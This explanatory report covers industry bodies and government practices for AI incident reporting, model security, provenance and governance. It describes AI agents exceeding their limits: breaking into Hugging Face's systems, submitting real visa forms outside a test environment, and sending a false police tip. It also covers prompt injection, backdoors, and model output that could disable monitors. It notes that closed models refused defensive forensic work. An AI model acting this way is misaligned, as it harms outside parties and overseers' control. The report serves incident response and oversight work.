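# Shared industry work on AI incident reporting, model security, provenance and governance

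## The four work areas and the organisations behind them

Companies that build, host and use artificial intelligence (AI) compete with one another but face the same faults and attackers. Since 2023, many of them have joined industry bodies that exchange warnings, write security guidance and draft common standards. Their joint work, most of it voluntary, falls into four areas: incident reporting, model security, provenance and governance. The bodies differ considerably in who may join and what they produce, and several of the largest AI companies belong to some but not others.

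### Models, agents and the four questions

A model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run or alter the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access (closed models), while others publish them for anyone to download (open-weight models). Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

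An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can take a series of actions to complete a task. The software around the model, called the harness, gives the model context, carries out the actions the model requests and can record them. Guardrails are the limits on what the agent may do. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, emphasises the harness, describing it in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* as "the scaffolding that determines how an agent behaves in practice". The Foundation adds that systems of several smaller models have often outperformed larger models in recent evaluations because of how their builders connected them.

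*AI security has to be built in the open*, by the Open Secure AI Alliance, divides an agent system into seven layers, from the model to the hardware that holds protected keys and evidence. The layers between are the agent's memory and context, the harness, the rules and identities that apply, the points where software can block an action, and the means of stopping the agent and undoing its work. A developer can guard its weights perfectly and still have a serious accident if one of the other layers fails.

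A hypothetical case shows how the four areas divide the work. A software company downloads an open-weight model and builds an agent on it. The company assigns the agent to clear old files from a customer's servers, but it deletes live records.

Incident reporting is meant to establish what went wrong. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, or breaks a security or policy limit, though each scheme sets its own threshold. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. The deletion would have been a near miss if a locked folder had happened to stop it. Either way, the company needs to know the agent's instructions, what it did and when, and other companies that run similar agents would like to know the cause.

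Model security means protecting a model, its weights and the systems around it from theft, tampering and misuse. For example, an attacker could plant a hidden instruction in a file that an AI agent reads, or change a model's weights before a company installs them.

Provenance is a record of where a model or dataset came from and what people have done to it since. A company that downloads a model can use this record to check that the file is the one the developer published, and to find out whether anyone retrained it along the way and on what data.

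The last area is governance, which means assigning responsibilities, controls, checks and audits within and between organisations. In this case, somebody gave the agent permission to delete live records, and perhaps somebody else should have had to approve that. Governance here would have to cover the model's developer, the software company and the customer.

### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use the names of three activities in the first area interchangeably. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes them by timing, direction, purpose and actors.

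Information sharing is ongoing and mostly happens before anything has gone wrong. Developers, researchers, governments and civil society groups exchange findings, threat intelligence and lessons to learn together and prevent harm. This depends on trust, and the Forum warns that sharing quickly loses value once participants fear that what they share will expose them to a regulatory penalty, a lawsuit or a loss to a competitor.

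Incident reporting starts when an event meets defined criteria. Information then goes one way, usually from a company to a regulator or oversight body, within a set period. The purpose is to let the authority know what is happening and supervise it. A law or order generally requires the report, though a company can also report voluntarily.

Incident response means containing an incident, repairing the damage and recovering from it in real time. The developer's technical, legal and security teams lead it. They may bring in outside lawyers, forensic consultants or, in serious cases, government agencies, so who shares information with whom depends on the circumstances.

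In the case of the deleted records, response means cutting off the agent's access and restoring the backup. Reporting means notifying a regulator if the loss crosses a legal threshold. Sharing would have helped if another company had told its peers a month earlier that its own agent had misread the same kind of instruction.

The Forum draws several practical conclusions from this distinction. An overly broad legal definition of "incident" brings in so many reports that the serious ones are hard to find, and companies interpret a vague definition differently, so nobody can compare their reports. The Forum would leave near misses and odd signals below the threshold to voluntary sharing. Sharing information in a forum should not itself trigger a duty to report, because companies would then hold information back. Reporting deadlines should not assume that a company already knows the root cause.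 Receiving reports does not give an authority the staff or procedures to act on them.

These points are sensible, but the Forum's members would have to file the reports, so a narrow definition suits them. That interest does not make the argument about noise wrong, but the argument leaves open who should decide that a near miss is minor. If companies report near misses only through a voluntary channel, an authority may not learn of a pattern until it has led to an incident.

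The Forum uses the word "reporting" only for notices to governments and other authorities, while others also use it for notices to an industry exchange. The Open Secure AI Alliance's proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), for example, would collect accounts of incidents and near misses from companies in confidence. A company would send SAFE an account after a particular event, as it would with a regulator. But SAFE would have no public authority, and the lessons would go back to the participants, which is closer to sharing. So when a company is said to have "reported" an incident, the meaning depends on who received the report.

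### The bodies and their remits

The Frontier Model Forum is the oldest of the bodies devoted to frontier AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it on 26 July 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). Amazon and Meta joined later, and the Forum's *Membership* page lists all six companies today. To join, companies must show that they can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, that they are committed to safety, and that they are willing to contribute. These criteria limit membership to developers, so a bank or a hospital that uses their models could not qualify. In March 2025, the members signed an agreement to share certain kinds of risk information.

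The Coalition for Secure AI, or CoSAI, dates from 2024 and works quite differently. It is a project of OASIS Open, a consortium that develops technical standards, and anyone who signs its contributor agreement can take part in the technical work. Money buys a vote. Each sponsoring organisation has one seat on the governing board, which approves the official publications, and a technical steering committee has one more. CoSAI names co-chairs from Google and Cisco for the board and from IBM and Anthropic for the committee. It has four workstreams:

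- Software supply chain security for AI systems. Contributors extend existing methods for recording how software was built, above all the SLSA framework (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), so that they also cover who trained a model, how, and whether anyone has tampered with it since.
- Preparing defenders for a changing cybersecurity landscape. This group works out which defences organisations need to pay for as AI models become better at attacking computer systems.
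- AI security risk governance, which is to produce a classification of risks and controls, a checklist and a scorecard with which an organisation can judge its own readiness.
- Secure design patterns for agentic systems, meaning reusable designs and threat models for agents and for the infrastructure on which they run.

Of the four work areas, CoSAI's workstreams cover model security, provenance and governance. None of them gives companies a channel for reporting incidents.

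The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, is older than the current wave of AI bodies and works more broadly on the security of open-source software. AI has become a larger part of its work. In the second quarter of 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Notes Quarter of Growth with New Members*, OpenSSF took in a project that uses AI to find and patch vulnerabilities automatically, and published a secure coding guide for Python. In March the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenSSF and a sister project, Alpha-Omega, administer the grants. One reason for the funding was that AI tools now find flaws in open-source code much faster, and the volunteers who maintain the code must deal with them.

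The same pressure led to Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched on 25 June 2026. Akrites gives the most critical open-source projects a shared security response team and a single confidential process for disclosing vulnerabilities. It handles flaws in any kind of software, but it would not cover an AI agent that misbehaves without exploiting a software flaw.

Two other bodies work from the perspective of organisations that buy and use AI. The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies from many industries, publishes standards for recording where datasets come from. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, publishes catalogues of security controls that suppliers can assess themselves against. These catalogues first covered cloud services and now also cover AI.

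| Body | Founded | Members | Remit | Kind of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Safety and security of frontier models | Issue briefs; confidential exchange among members |
| CoSAI | 2024 | Sponsoring companies; open to individual contributors | Secure development and use of AI | White papers, risk classifications, open-source tools |
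| Open Secure AI Alliance | July 2026 | More than 120 companies and open-source groups | Open tools to defend software and agents | Software contributions; requests for comments |
| OpenSSF | 2020 | Technology companies and open-source developers | Security of open-source software | Guides, tools, training |
| Data & Trust Alliance | Before the 2023 wave | Large companies across industries | Responsible use of data and AI | Data provenance standards |
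| Cloud Security Alliance | Before the 2023 wave | Cloud providers, their customers, security professionals | Security of cloud services and AI | Control catalogues, self-assessments |

### The Open Secure AI Alliance and its absentees

The chip maker Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models. Raj's *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir* lists the 37 founding members, including Cisco, IBM and Hugging Face. The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* connects the launch with the release that summer of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI that was nearly as capable as the leading models.

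Both events are relevant to Nvidia's argument, in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, that defenders need capable models they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. Hugging Face had tried to analyse the intrusion with closed AI tools, which refused because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then ran an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on its own machines. Nvidia acknowledges that people can misuse open models, but says that closed weights do not stop a determined attacker either.

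In the announcement, the Alliance also asks governments not to impose blanket restrictions on open frontier models. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, told an audience in Prague that, with new laws under discussion in Washington, "we're trying to get in front of this conversation", Tech.eu reported. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, John Strand, who owns the firm Black Hills Information Security, had already criticised many such initiatives as attempts to set industry standards before governments step in. The Alliance is both an engineering project and a policy campaign, and Nvidia has a stake in both because it sells the chips on which companies would run open models.

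Members have brought engineering tools for separate layers of an agent system. HPE contributes to SPIFFE and SPIRE, which give software services and agents an identity that others can verify. Hugging Face offers Safetensors, a file format for storing model weights without the risk of hidden executable code. IBM and Red Hat supply digitally signed patches. Microsoft has a system in which several AI agents look for software bugs and debate them, and Nvidia has published a research framework for harnesses. SPIFFE and Safetensors both predate the Alliance, so what it calls a shared defence stack is so far partly a collection of members' existing projects.

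Nvidia soon gave up control of the Alliance so that no single vendor would steer it, according to Techzine. The Linux Foundation, a partner since the launch, announced on 2 September that it was taking the Alliance in, and issued a press release about the move on 14 September (Linux Foundation, 2026). Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* describes the Foundation as neutral ground for companies that compete with each other. The Foundation now vets new applicants.

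SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported more than 120 members on 4 August, eight days after the alliance launched with 37 founders. Amazon was not a founder but appears on Nvidia's longer list of partners. In October, Tech.eu found that four large developers were still missing, namely Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. These four, together with Amazon and Microsoft, make up the Frontier Model Forum.

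Weatherford answered that "a number of big companies" had not signed, and that the Linux Foundation still had a queue of hundreds of companies to vet. He also pointed to the number of participants as a sign of the Alliance's standing. The queue may explain why some companies are missing, but not why Anthropic is. According to The Stack, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained at the time of the launch that he was worried people would turn open-weight models into weapons, and that he wanted mandatory safety testing for all models. The absence of OpenAI and Google is harder to explain. Both have released open-weight models, and Tech.eu cites an earlier TechCrunch report that both signed the open letter from which the Alliance grew. Neither has given a clear public reason for staying out.

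Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, told Infosecurity Magazine that the major developers "need to be at the table" and that the industry needs rules on liability for agents that exceed their scope. He is surely right that an incident exchange needs the major developers, since they run the most capable agents and see failures that others do not. Their absence matters less for open security tools, because anyone can use the tools without joining. The four absent companies also still take part in some joint security work, as the CoSAI chairs from Google and Anthropic and the grants to OpenSSF show. Gene Moody of the software company Action1 raised a doubt that applies whichever companies join. He argued that once someone runs an open model on a private machine, its safety controls are one more layer of software to remove.

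GitLab, which makes software development tools, has since joined, as it announced on 19 October in *Building AI security in the open* (2026). Nvidia's partner list in late October still included none of the four missing developers, but it also omitted GitLab, so it may be out of date.

Three of the four are planning a body of their own. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea, which came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cites people familiar with the plan who expect a launch at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.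 The tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which relays the same reporting, adds that SAFA would set qualifications for independent auditors and write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents. If both plans go ahead, SAFE and SAFA would both address how companies report incidents, but the three developers behind SAFA are not currently in the Alliance that proposed SAFE.

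### From a draft to a binding rule

The documents these bodies publish differ greatly in how binding they are, and press coverage does not always distinguish between them. A request for comments is a draft published to collect objections. SAFE is at this stage. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents the text of 4 August as the start of a community discussion. The text imposes no obligations, and its details may change.

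A white paper approved by CoSAI's governing board is finished advice that the sponsors stand behind. Readers are free to ignore it, and outsiders usually cannot easily test a company's claim to follow it.

A specification sets out requirements precisely enough for two companies to build products that work together, or for a tester to judge whether a product passes. In June, the Linux Foundation formed the Appia Foundation to write specifications for AI models, systems and applications, along with test criteria and assessment methods (Linux Foundation, 2026). Its members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Specifications are voluntary until a customer writes them into a contract or a legislator refers to them in a law.

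Binding rules, such as the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, apply whether or not a company has joined an industry initiative. In 2026, OpenSSF published guides to help open-source maintainers understand the obligations the Act creates.

Australia plans binding rules for frontier AI that would go beyond the industry's own arrangements. On 10 November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate for security controls, independent evaluation of models and rapid notification of incidents, with a new regulator and "significant penalties" for companies that fail to comply. None of the industry bodies has comparable powers over a company that never joined it. The rules are not yet law, and Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the government has published no draft legislation, starting date or thresholds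 for deciding which companies the rules would cover.

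## What a company records and does when an incident happens

Before anyone outside hears of an incident, the company running the AI system has to notice it, judge how serious it is, stop it, save the evidence and restore the service. It also has to decide whom to tell, sometimes while a legal deadline is running. Two voluntary guides, one from industry and one from the American government, cover this work.

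CoSAI's workstream on preparing defenders produced the industry document, *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announced it on 18 November 2025 as a guide to threats that older response plans do not cover, such as poisoned training data and stolen models.

Three federal agencies wrote the government document: NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology), which develops technical standards; the NSA (National Security Agency); and CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They published it on 16 October 2026 as *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" here means AI. An executive order directs federal agencies to use the new term in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST,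 NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices follow from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, quote as calling for AI to become part of existing incident response doctrine.

### Why ordinary security logs may miss the cause

Most companies already log their network traffic, the activity on each machine and the accounts that sign in. These records are good at exposing intruders, who often have to do something an ordinary user would not. But an agent that goes wrong usually does so with access the company gave it. In the case of the deleted customer records, the server's log would show an account deleting files it had permission to delete, but not the agent's instructions, what it had read beforehand, or whether it had mistaken a live folder for an old one.

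NIST held a workshop on the problem in May 2026, with more than 400 participants. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants found that conventional monitoring may not capture hostile instructions, changes in a model's behaviour or unauthorised actions by an agent. They wanted companies to record the instruction, the action and what happens in between. Japan AISI, the Japanese AI Safety Institute, gives a practical reason for doing so. A company that cannot see the basis for a system's decisions may be unable to tell how far an incident extends, and may then shut down much more than it needs to.

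CoSAI lists the details to log for each step of an AI system's work. The most useful for reconstructing an agent's actions are:

- the time, and the user or machine account that acted
- the full text of the prompt and of the model's output
- the name and version of the model
- the documents the system retrieved
- every call the agent made to a tool
- an identifier that links all the steps of one session, even across several services.

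The original output matters because a model may respond differently to the same prompt a second time. Investigators therefore cannot count on rerunning the agent to see what it did.

Ordinary logs are still useful for checking an agent's account of what it did. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues that this account is a claim rather than evidence. The system on which the agent acted writes its own log, which the agent should not be able to change. An investigator would want the agent's record to see what it was trying to do and the system's log to see what it did.

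Logged prompts and outputs can contain personal or confidential information. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in the NIST workshop saw a tension between keeping these records for investigators and protecting the information in them. A company that rents its agent from a supplier may not hold the records, so the participants proposed that the contract include audit rights, notice of incidents and commitments to keep evidence.

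### Control incidents, near misses and the word "uninstructed"

The three agencies call an event a "control incident" when the AI system itself causes the trouble. One or more AI agents must have taken "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits may be explicit or implicit, but they must be intended to define the agent's task or maintain human oversight. The event counts even if it affects no one outside the company. A control near miss falls short of a control incident but presents a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

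In a cybersecurity incident, by contrast, a system or its information is the target. An event can be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident, for example when an agent breaks into another company's system without being told to. But an agent can also cause a control incident without a break-in, by making a payment or moving a machine without authorisation.

CISA had earlier used a security-based definition of an incident in an exercise with more than 50 AI experts. As quoted by SecurityWeek, it covered events that jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the AI system, of connected systems or of the information on them. The definition would be a poor fit for an agent that worked properly but went beyond its task.

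An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, even though the attacker had no right to instruct the agent. They treat actions caused by a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately planted in the model, the same way.

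*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a real case of uninstructed behavior. In a test, Anthropic gave a model a practice copy of a US government form to fill in. When the copy failed to load, the model submitted the real form on the State Department's public website instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said its systems had remained secure. Neither Anthropic nor an attacker had told the model to use the live site, and the practice environment was plainly meant to mark the limits of the task. If a network rule had blocked the connection to the live site, the same attempt would probably have been a near miss.

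Suppose a company uses an agent to sort job applications. One applicant's file contains hidden text telling the agent to send the shortlist to an outside address, and the agent sends it. The company has lost confidential information and has a cybersecurity incident. Under the agencies' definition, however, this is not a control incident, because the applicant directed the action. It would have been one if the agent had sent the shortlist to that address without the hidden text.

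Separating the two cases matters because they require different responses. After an injection, the company needs to find the attacker's text and screen what its agents read. A control incident has no attacker, so the company has to examine the agent and its limits. Nobody can tell which case it is when the first alert arrives, and finding out later depends on whether the company has kept the application file exactly as the agent read it. An injected instruction can also start an event in which the agent then goes further than the attacker asked. The agencies say only that they do not treat injected actions as the "primary cause" of a control incident, which leaves such mixed cases open to interpretation.

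### The ten practices

| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Build organisational and personnel response readiness | Give agents only the access their tasks require; run drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure monitors | Watch the model, harness, host machine and network; keep agents away from the logs |
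| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence<br>6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Preserve the agent's environment; pause similar agents |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume | Rebuild from verified copies; test the new controls |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify government<br>10. Share information publicly | Tell the owners of affected systems; send voluntary reports to NIST and the NSA |

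Much of this is established security practice. The main change is that the agencies advise companies to build their controls assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses and configuration errors. The agent's instructions should state the task's scope and restrictions, but technical limits have to hold even if the agent does not follow those instructions. For instance, an agent that needs the internet should, where possible, reach only approved addresses, through a gateway that the company monitors.

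Saul (2026), who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends four preparations that would help any company with agents: listing the accounts and keys its agents use, mapping where their data goes, writing down how each system tends to fail, and drawing up a decision tree for containment. The tree should cover what the company can isolate without halting its business and the consequences of doing nothing.

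### From the first alert to the restart

Detecting an incident can take much longer than all the steps that follow. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026, and according to TechRadar the tip went unnoticed for 72 days. The agencies recommend defining what each agent may do, so that a monitor can check the agent's actions against that definition. They also suggest canaries, which are decoys that no legitimate task would touch, so that any contact with one raises an alarm.

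Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports testimony to Congress by Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, on how frontier companies monitor the models they test. Painter said it is standard practice to rely almost entirely on AI systems for this, because there is too much data for people to read. The agencies caution against relying on AI alone. They want companies to attack their own monitors in tests, and to assume that a monitored model's output may contain something designed to disable the monitor.

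The company then rates the incident's severity. CoSAI's criteria are the seriousness of the event, how far it could spread, the regulatory consequences and the effect on customers. The agencies mention the agent's uninstructed actions and their impact on systems inside and outside the company. They ask each company to set its own criteria and scores in advance, but list severity scores among the subjects for future work. There is no common scale yet, so companies could rate the same incident differently. A company that judged the visa applications by the damage would rate them as minor, but one concerned with control might rate them much higher, because a model had left its test environment and repeatedly submitted forms to a government.

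Containment has to be quick and cover everything the agent can use. Participants in the NIST workshop pointed out that isolating one machine may not stop an agent with access to several connected services. A fuller account of the later practices in the National Law Review lists automatic shutdown of the affected agent, a pause for similar ones, and withdrawal of any credentials the agent obtained. The company should then rebuild the affected environments and check for anything the agent left behind that could restart the activity. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that shutdown policies should also cover monitor failures, which could otherwise leave an agent running unobserved.

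Shutting down quickly can destroy evidence. CoSAI recommends making forensic copies before containment, including copies of the model's weights and the databases it draws on. Copying first works well for a compromised chatbot that is sitting idle, but it is hard to justify while an agent is deleting records. The agencies' approach relies more on time-stamped logs made before the alert, which are hard to tamper with and detailed enough to reconstruct the agent's actions, tool calls and recorded reasoning. After the shutdown, the company should preserve whatever the investigation needs from the weights, intermediate versions of the model, the environment and the network logs. It should also keep records of the actions its controls blocked, since a series of blocked attempts may reveal more than the one that succeeded. The proposed SAFE exchange has its own list of evidence to keep.

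Investigators can use AI to search all this material, but the agencies want people to verify the key facts and want models from a different family to cross-check them. A company also needs tools that will work during an incident. SANS, a security training organisation, asks in a self-assessment whether a company could switch to its own computing capacity if its model provider refused to process the evidence, as happened to Hugging Face.

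Before restarting an agent, the company should rebuild from verified copies, fix the weakness and confirm that its monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work. A useful test is to replay the recorded incident against the strengthened controls to see whether they would have caught it. The model does not have to repeat its behaviour, because the company is testing the controls. Work should resume only after senior leaders have accepted the remaining risk, and the company should record that decision.

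Incidents during training need extra care because the model is still learning. The agencies warn against recovery procedures that reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect next time. For example, a developer who trains a model on the monitor's alarms may teach it to avoid triggering them without changing the underlying behaviour.

The agencies advise companies to notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including those who were not its final target. Companies should meet their legal duties first, then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA. Where appropriate, they should also inform the public as early as feasible.

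Companies have strong incentives to say less about an incident. IT Brew's *How to conduct a postmortem that makes a company better* cites a 2026 survey by the security company Bitdefender, in which 55.2% of 1,200 IT and security professionals said that someone had told them to keep a breach confidential. In a smaller survey by VikingCloud, another security company, respondents said that 47% of incidents went unreported for fear of professional repercussions. Both companies sell security products, and the surveys concern breaches in general, so they are weak evidence of how often AI developers stay silent. AI developers do face a similar pressure, because a candid report, as Hoefer notes, may set out what failed and when the company knew, which is what a plaintiff would want. In the National Law Review, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green observes that the ten practices do not address legal privilege,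 and suggests that companies conduct investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. That may protect the company, but it could also keep useful lessons from others.

### CoSAI's stages, roles and playbooks

CoSAI's framework divides incident response into five stages: preparation, detection and analysis, containment, eradication and recovery, and post-incident activities. Eradication means removing the cause, for instance by deleting poisoned data or returning to an earlier version of the model. CoSAI recommends reviewing the incident within one to two weeks of resolving it, and looking for faults in the system rather than someone to blame.

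A sample chart divides the work among four roles. An AI engineer takes the model offline, but an incident commander is accountable for that decision and consults the legal team. Communications staff handle outside statements, for which the legal team is accountable. The engineer both carries out the technical investigation and is accountable for it. This is convenient in a small company, but it means the people who built a system judge what went wrong with it. Consulting the legal team could also be too slow when an agent acts within seconds, and the agencies' automatic shutdown seems better for such cases.

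CoSAI also divides responsibility between companies. Providers of models and agents should make them robust, secure the infrastructure and build in standard guardrails. The organisations using them should control the prompts and context, filter what the application does and detect incidents. In the case of the deleted records, the software company would therefore be responsible for detecting the incident, rather than the model's developer.

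The framework includes six sample playbooks in CACAO, a standard format that lets different security tools carry out the same sequence of steps. One covers prompt injection. The software scans user messages, retrieved documents and agent settings for hostile instructions. It suspends the session if a user message contains one, filters or re-ranks a suspect document, and disables an agent whose settings contain one. In each case it then alerts the security team and logs the event. The other five playbooks cover poisoned training data, two kinds of attack on an agent's memory, manipulated labels in a document database, and stolen cloud credentials.

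All six concern attacks. The framework has an entry for "Rogue Agentic AI", meaning an agent that takes unexpected actions, but its example is an assistant that closes a curtain when the user says thanks. Less than a year later, companies were investigating agents that had broken into other organisations' systems.

### Scope, testing and criticism

Neither document quite fits a company like the one whose agent deleted customer records. CoSAI wrote its playbooks for such organisations, but the playbooks assume an attacker. The agencies describe this kind of incident, but mainly for developers and evaluators. CISA specifies unreleased agents that may be running with reduced safeguards. The agencies say the practices "may also apply" to companies that deploy agents, but don't specify which practices.

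Both documents contain advice that an outsider could test. An auditor could use the agent's account to try to alter a log, trigger a shutdown, or ask to see the replay of an old incident. CoSAI recommends quarterly exercises and suggests measuring response times, and a company can run its playbooks on a test system. Some of the agencies' advice is too vague to test. They want companies to "abide by good engineering practices" and to be able to stop an agent "rapidly", but they don't say how quickly. A company could sincerely claim to follow either piece of advice and still perform badly. A more demanding question in the SANS self-assessment is whether a company could prove that nobody had tampered with its files, or could only say that it had found no evidence of tampering.

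The agencies also recommend independent auditors, but people disagree about who should do that work. According to Johnson, critics say Anthropic and OpenAI depend too heavily on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the two companies do not use established incident response firms.

The most detailed criticism is the TechRadar article of 3 December. Its author counts roughly 30 reports of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. In about half of them, the actions reached an outside party. None of the affected organisations was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so none belonged to the document's main audience. The author also objects that the definition leaves out injected agents, and that the monitoring practice lists the model, harness, host and network but not identity, meaning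 the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts.

Late notice gives victims less time to save evidence. OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened. Many organisations keep logs for 90 days, so a victim told that late would have had six days to save them. Google took about four months to confirm a breach of three companies, by which time logs kept for 90 days would have been deleted.

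The argument about victims is convincing, even though the author has a commercial interest in selling them security. The complaint about identity is only partly fair, because the agencies tell companies to restrict agents' access and withdraw credentials, and refer to separate federal guidance on protecting identity tokens. Injected agents fall under ordinary cybersecurity guidance and CoSAI's playbooks, so companies still have some advice on them even though one definition leaves them out.

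The article mentions only one response from NIST, a plan to work on agentic systems in later phases, but NIST's road map addresses part of the criticism. MeriTalk reports that the agency intends to revise its general incident response guide, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a second on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. The second part could cover companies that deploy agents, but NIST has not set a deadline for either part.

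## Confidential exchange of incidents between companies

When a company works out why its agent went wrong, companies that run similar agents would benefit from knowing. Two industry arrangements aim to share such knowledge in confidence. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share warnings about flaws, attacks and dangerous capabilities in frontier models. This agreement is in use, though outsiders can see little of it. The Open Secure AI Alliance has drafted a proposal for an exchange called SAFE, which would take accounts of particular incidents from a far wider group of companies.

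### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum announced the agreement on 28 March 2025 in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum had spent about a year working with its members' technical experts and lawyers to determine what the companies could share and what legal protection they would need. It had also tried some briefings on material that members had already published. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and OpenAI published threat reports, the Forum helped notify researchers doing similar work at other member companies.

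The agreement covers confidential exchange as well. All six members signed it and take part in the pilot. The Forum calls the agreement voluntary and describes it as enabling members to share, so a member can apparently still keep a finding to itself. Whatever a member does share has to fall into one of three categories:

- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws that compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended functionality. Jailbreaks belong here, as do poisoned training data and inputs crafted to make a model fail.
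- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a frontier model or to manipulate it. A member might describe a likely attacker, a route of attack or the technical traces an attacker leaves behind.
- Capabilities of concern, which could cause harm to society on a large scale. The Forum's examples are capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, offensive cyberattacks, and model autonomy.

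For example, a researcher at one company might find a prompt that gets its model to explain a difficult step in producing a pathogen. The company would send the prompt in confidence to specialists at the other five, who would try it on their own models. If it works, they can train their models to refuse and adjust the filters around them. The Forum keeps the scope narrow so that the teams who build such fixes get the information without also receiving many warnings they cannot use.

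The agreement also limits what those teams may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses. A member may use the information to detect threats, monitor for unusual behaviour, look for vulnerabilities in its own systems and strengthen its safeguards. It may also use it to prepare incident response plans, evaluate models, conduct safety research and write internal safety policies. The ninth use is safe model development, which includes generating artificial training data to close a known safety gap.

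A member could share what it learned from an incident if the information belonged to one of the three categories, but the Forum describes no event that obliges a member to send a notice, and no deadline for sending one. Some incidents might not be covered at all, such as the one in which an agent deleted a customer's live records. The agent's misreading of an instruction might count as a weakness in the model's intended functionality, but the agreement is for severe risks to national security and public safety. The software company that ran the agent is also not a member, so it would have to tell the model's developer and hope that the developer passed the lesson on.

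### Intellectual property and antitrust law

A warning about a danger can also reveal commercially useful information. A jailbreak may show a rival how a company's filters work, and a report that an unreleased model can plan a cyberattack also indicates how far the company has got in training it. The limits on use offer some protection, because a recipient may use the information to repair its own safeguards but not to improve its products in general. These uses are difficult to separate in model development, where the same training can make a model both safer and more attractive to customers. Compliance is also hard to check, because only the recipient knows exactly what went into its training data.

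Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition, and the six members compete for many of the same customers. A regular private exchange would be legally risky if it covered prices, release dates or product plans, because the companies could use it to coordinate. A warning about a jailbreak is much easier to defend, since it helps each company protect its users without revealing rivals' prices or release plans.

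Capabilities of concern are probably the hardest category to keep within these limits. The companies need to know early if models are developing dangerous capabilities, but early news about a rival's model is also commercially valuable. An agreement among members to delay their models in response to such news would be even harder to defend, because the nine permitted uses cover only what a company does with its own models, systems, research and policies.

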